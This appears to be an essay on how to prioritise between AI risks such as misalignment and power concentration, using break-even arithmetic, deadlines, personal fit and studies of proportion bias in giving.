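A fix this cheap raises the question of why nobody has already paid for it. There may be a good explanation, such as companies having little commercial reason to prevent misuse. But if other companies have tried the same filter and attackers got round it within a week, its low cost is no reason to fund it, because it doesn't work.

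### A window that is about to close

Some work is possible only for a short time. 80,000 Hours makes this point about rules for dividing up resources in space, in a list of problems that deserve more exploration. Constitutions and treaties are hard to renegotiate. People may also agree on fair rules more easily while they can't tell which rules would favour them.

Both reasons apply to rules about who may command an army's AI systems. Before the army buys the systems, legislators from every party can support a rule that no single official may control them all, since any party might lose the next election. Once a president controls the systems, his party has a reason to oppose the rule, and he may be able to block it.

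Suppose a lawyer could do two jobs that each take a year. Drafting the army rule would remove 0.008 points of risk, but only if she does it this year. Drafting a liability law that covers misaligned AI would remove 0.02 points whether she does it this year or next. She should draft the army rule first, because she can then do both jobs and remove 0.028 points, whereas starting with the liability law would remove only 0.02.

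But suppose another piece of work on misalignment, also worth 0.02 points, will be available next year. Then she should work on misalignment in both years and remove 0.04 points, even though she will miss the chance to do the other job. A deadline is a reason to do a job sooner if she is going to do it at all, but it doesn't make the job worth more than the work it would replace.

Work on a larger risk can also have a deadline, even if the danger is further away. If a method for aligning superintelligence takes ten years to develop and superintelligence arrives in ten years, research has to start now. So anyone who puts a smaller risk first because it will arrive sooner should compare when work on each risk has to begin, rather than when each catastrophe would happen.

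### Someone with an unusual advantage

The most pressing risk for someone who would be equally good at anything can still be the wrong choice for most people, because people differ in talents, experience and temperament. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason to consider problems below the top of its list.

Suppose an average newcomer would remove 0.002 points of risk a year by working on misalignment and 0.001 by working on power concentration. A lawyer who has spent twenty years writing military contracts might be five times as productive as that newcomer on power concentration and half as productive on misalignment. She would remove 0.005 points a year by working on power concentration, the smaller risk, and 0.001 by working on misalignment.

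A researcher's choice should depend on how much better she is in one field than in the other, not on how good she is compared with her colleagues. A generalist who would be five times as productive as average in both fields should still choose misalignment, because her talent multiplies the value of her work in both by the same factor.

Organisations can have an even larger advantage in working on a particular risk. A competition authority can block a merger between two leading AI companies, which no alignment laboratory can do, but its economists could contribute little to alignment research. In practice, they may be choosing between working on power concentration and reviewing a supermarket merger.

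People can easily misjudge how well they would do in a field they have never tried. A three-month project is a fairly short test for someone about to commit ten years. They should also test the option that attracts them less, because trying only the work they already like won't tell them much about the other.

### A field without its first few competent people

The first few people in a field can be worth more than the estimated value of their own work, because they also find out whether others should join them. 80,000 Hours reports that many of its advisers guessed 5% to 20% of the effective altruism movement's resources should ideally go to problems the movement had not historically worked on much. Its list of candidate problems includes stable totalitarianism, which is closely related to extreme power concentration.

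Suppose a person-year spent on misalignment is worth one unit, and a person-year spent on tests for secret loyalties in AI systems has a 10% chance of being worth three units and a 90% chance of being worth 0.2. The work on tests is then worth 0.48 units on average, so an ordinary newcomer should choose misalignment.

Now suppose that two people could find out in a year which of these is true, and that 50 others would move for a year if the answer were good. The two people give up about one unit between them by leaving misalignment. They have a 10% chance of enabling 50 people to produce two more units each, so the expected gain is ten units. That is about ten times what they give up, even though the exploration will probably lead nowhere.

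This depends on the pioneers being able to tell whether the work is any good. According to 80,000 Hours, the ideal person for an unexplored problem is self-motivated, creative and willing to work things out without much training or support, and may have to create their own job. A weak pioneer could do harm by making a promising field look hopeless, or by persuading 50 people to join a bad one. The calculation also assumes that the 50 are willing to move, and exploring loses nearly all its value if they would keep working on misalignment whatever the pioneers found.

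### When the larger risk keeps its place

The larger risk should come first whenever the smaller one's advantage is below the break-even point. Suppose the same effort would remove similar shares of each risk, which is roughly what the 272 experts expected of a package of mitigations. If the areas are also equally crowded, the choice depends only on the size of the risks.

The smaller risk may also have too few good projects to absorb a big budget. If those projects need only $20 million, a foundation with $500 million should fund them and then turn to the larger risk. Some work on a larger risk, such as improving security at AI companies, also reduces the smaller one.

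Even if two projects would lower their risks by the same number of percentage points, the one that addresses the larger risk can do slightly more good. Suppose again that misalignment is a 20% risk and power concentration a 5% risk, that the risks are independent, and that either outcome would ruin the future. The chance of avoiding both is 80% × 95%, or 76%.

| Change | Chance of avoiding both | Gain in percentage points |
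|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 0 |
| Larger risk falls from 20% to 19% | 76.95% | 0.95 |
| Smaller risk falls from 5% to 4% | 76.8% | 0.80 |

The same effect makes other risks look minor to people who think takeover is nearly certain, but it is much weaker at these odds. Cutting the larger risk by one percentage point is worth about 19% more than cutting the smaller one by the same amount, which raises the break-even advantage from 4 to 4.75.

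This correction is usually too small to matter. The philosopher Adam Elga accepted in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that the difference is modest if the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%. For risks of 10% and 5%, cutting the larger by one percentage point is worth only about 6% more than cutting the smaller by the same amount. The correction also assumes that the risks are independent. If the two catastrophes could never both happen and preventing one didn't make the other more likely, cutting either risk by one point would add one point to the chance of avoiding both.

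### Why a society can't rank catastrophes one at a time

Governments also face the problem that preventing a catastrophe can cost enough to make everyone noticeably poorer. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that dealing with catastrophes in order of seriousness can then be a mistake.

They start with two catastrophes, each of which would certainly halve future consumption. Society would be willing to give up 40% of its consumption to avert one of them, but only 60% to avert both. Suppose averting each costs 35%. Averting one is worthwhile, but averting the second is then worth only about a third of the remaining consumption, which is slightly less than its cost. Society should therefore avert only one, even though each looks worth averting on its own.

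With three catastrophes, the best one to avert alone may not belong in the best combination. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society would give up half its consumption to avert the largest catastrophe, and averting it costs a third of consumption. Society would give up 37.5% to avert either of the two smaller ones, which cost 20% each. The table applies their formula to the possible combinations, and a higher score means greater welfare.

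| Catastrophes averted | Consumption left after paying | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.00 |
| One smaller | 80% | 1.28 |
| Largest | 67% | 1.33 |
| Largest and one smaller | 53% | 1.39 |
| All three | 43% | 1.37 |
| Both smaller | 64% | 1.41 |

Society does best by averting the two smaller risks, because averting the largest costs so much that too little is left for anything else. If society could avert only one of the three, it should choose the largest. But a government that averted the largest first would have to reverse that decision to reach the best combination.

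The best choice also depends on how strongly a society dislikes large losses. Martin and Pindyck made rough estimates for seven catastrophes: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. By these estimates, a society with a moderate dislike of large losses should avert all of them except earthquakes and climate change. A society with a stronger dislike should avert climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Martin and Pindyck call their figures speculative, so the fact that the list changes is more informative than which catastrophes are on it.

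None of this applies to a donor with a million dollars, whose grant has no noticeable effect on the world's consumption. Martin and Pindyck agree that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for small projects, as long as there are not too many. Their result would matter to governments considering a long halt to AI progress, which could cost a substantial share of future income and leave less money for defences against engineered pandemics. If the halt also made such pandemics less likely, governments should weigh that benefit, along with the reduction in AI risk, against the cost.

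In Martin and Pindyck's model, other dangers usually make it more valuable to avert a given catastrophe, because people who may become poorer suffer more from each further loss. But in the survival arithmetic, other dangers make it less valuable, because nothing is left to protect if one of them happens. A government should therefore ask whether a catastrophe would leave survivors who are worse off or end everything it wants to protect.

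### Preferring small risks because they can be eliminated

People can also favour a smaller risk for a bad reason. A donor might prefer eliminating a 2% risk to lowering a 20% risk to 17%, because the first project solves a problem completely. If the outcomes are equally bad and the projects cost the same, the second does more good because it lowers the risk by three percentage points instead of two.

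Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, looked for this preference among people with an interest in American waste policy. They sent a questionnaire to legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and waste experts. Response rates ranged from 9% for legislators to 45% for judges, so the answers may not represent these groups.

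One question described landfills that caused eight cases of cancer a year in a large city and four in a smaller one. Respondents ranked three ways to spend a limited budget. One halved the cases in both cities, another concentrated on the large city, and the last cleaned up the smaller city's landfill completely while doing less in the large city. For half the respondents, every option prevented six cases, and 18% of them ranked the complete cleanup first. This is weak evidence of a bias, since a third would have ranked it first by choosing at random.

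For the other half, the complete cleanup prevented only five cases, so it was clearly the worst option, but 42% failed to rank it last and 11% ranked it first. Some of the 42% may have added up the cases wrongly, so the 11% is a safer estimate of how many people strongly preferred to eliminate one risk. Economists and waste experts were among the least likely to show the bias. Baron and colleagues treat their conclusions about bias as tentative, because a postal survey can't show why people answered as they did.

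There is stronger evidence that people respond to the proportion of a problem they can solve. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 162 students whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugee camps. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day whatever the camp's size. Students chose to send it 93% of the time when the camp held 11,000 people, but only 59% of the time when it held 250,000. These figures leave out students who mistakenly thought the plane would save more lives in the smaller camp.

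In an earlier study of 54 students, 44% said outright that it was better to save 4,500 people in a small camp than in a large one, and 14% said the opposite. Preferring the small camp could make sense if clean water was more likely to cause a riot in a large camp, or if disease would spread faster there. But only one student mentioned riots, and several of the seven who mentioned contagion used it as a reason to help the larger camp.

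In a third study, 165 students said how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About 65% of them set a higher number for diseases that killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number each time.

The effect was much weaker when the students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save. About 60% ranked them by lives saved, and only 16% by the proportion of patients saved. A donor can do the same by writing down how many points each project removes next to the share of the risk it removes.

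Other researchers have found similar effects. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* summarises several experiments in which people became less willing to help a fixed number of victims as the total in need rose. Jenni and Loewenstein studied why people give more to save an identified person, such as a named child, than an unknown one. In their two studies, the most important cause was the proportion of those at risk who could be saved, which is high when the child is the only person at risk. In *Valuing life* (2024), Slovic argues that people strongly protect a single endangered life but value the same life less when it is part of a larger tragedy.

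These experiments were mostly about donations, illness and refugees, so they don't show how AI safety researchers choose. But the same feeling could make a narrow AI risk look more attractive to work on. Lowering the odds of AI takeover from 20% to 19.9% feels like a failure compared with closing the last gap in a company's biological safeguards, even if it prevents more expected harm.

### Whether people commonly choose causes by size

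There is little evidence that people commonly choose to work on a problem because it is the largest, without asking what their work would achieve, although critics of ranking by size sometimes suggest that they do.

The EPA's heavy spending on hazardous waste may be an example. *Science, Values, & Risk* attributes it mainly to the public's belief that hazardous waste was the country's most serious environmental threat. The agency's staff considered the risk relatively small, so the public may have misjudged how large the risks were rather than ignored what the money would achieve.

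The closest experimental support comes from Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic (2019), in *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit*. They showed people appeals for two charitable causes, either separately or together. When people saw both, they thought helping the cause they ranked as more important would do more good and cost less than when they saw it alone, regardless of the actual relative costs. A donor who regards takeover as the most important risk might similarly overestimate what a grant for alignment would achieve. But people can call a cause important for reasons other than its size.

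Other experiments show that people often ignore effectiveness, but not that they choose by size instead. Jonathan Berman and colleagues found that people frequently chose less effective charities even when they could easily compare the options. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2020), in *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness*, found that people don't realise how much more the best charities achieve than the average one. Someone who mistakenly believes that all charities are about equally effective has little reason to compare them and may reasonably choose by cause.

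In the ranking task in Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues' third study, the treatment that saved the most lives was also for the disease that killed the most people, so we can't tell whether the 60% who preferred it were choosing by lives saved or by the size of the disease. A better test would pair a large disease with a treatment that saves few lives, and a smaller disease with one that saves more.

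The claim that people confuse the size of a risk with how much extra effort would reduce it is plausible but poorly supported, and the experiments on proportions suggest that many people give large problems too little weight. A donor who works on the largest AI risk may have considered both size and marginal reduction and concluded that the largest risk should still come first.

### How to compare two risks

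Someone choosing between two AI risks can work through the following steps.

1. Decide what the extra effort is, such as a $2 million grant or the next five years of one person's career, and name the project it would most likely support on each risk.
2. Estimate the size of each risk over the same period, using equally broad definitions and including how bad the outcome would be. Divide the larger by the smaller to get the break-even advantage.
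3. Estimate the share of each risk that the effort would remove, beyond what other people would do in time anyway. Adjust for personal fit, deadlines and anything the work would reveal for others.
4. Divide the smaller risk's share by the larger risk's share. If the result is above the break-even advantage, put the smaller risk first.
5. If either outcome would ruin the future and one of the risks is above about 10%, apply the correction for survival.
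6. Repeat the comparison with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure for each estimate.

The last step will often produce overlapping ranges. Suppose a donor is 90% sure that risk A is between two and eight times as large as risk B, and 90% sure that a grant would remove between three and thirty times as large a share of B as of A. With the middle figures, about 4 and 9.5, the grant does 2.4 times as much good on B. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range runs from about 0.6 to 9 times as much, and B has about an 85% chance of being the better choice.

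A donor who can't learn any more should still choose the risk with the larger expected reduction, even if work on the other risk is more likely to achieve more. A project with a 30% chance of removing 0.1 points of risk, and otherwise no effect, has an expected reduction of 0.03 points. That is better than a certain reduction of 0.02 points, even though the project does worse 70% of the time.

More research is worthwhile if it could change the choice and would take little money and time compared with the gain from choosing better. Spending $20,000 to investigate a $2 million grant is easy to justify, but spending six months on the investigation may not be if one of the projects will have closed by then.

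If the two risks still look about equal, a small donor can fund whichever has the better project ready. Splitting a small grant adds little expected value, though a large funder should often split its money. Someone choosing a career can choose based on personal fit, or learn a skill useful for both. For example, a student deciding between misalignment and power concentration could learn to test AI systems for hidden goals.
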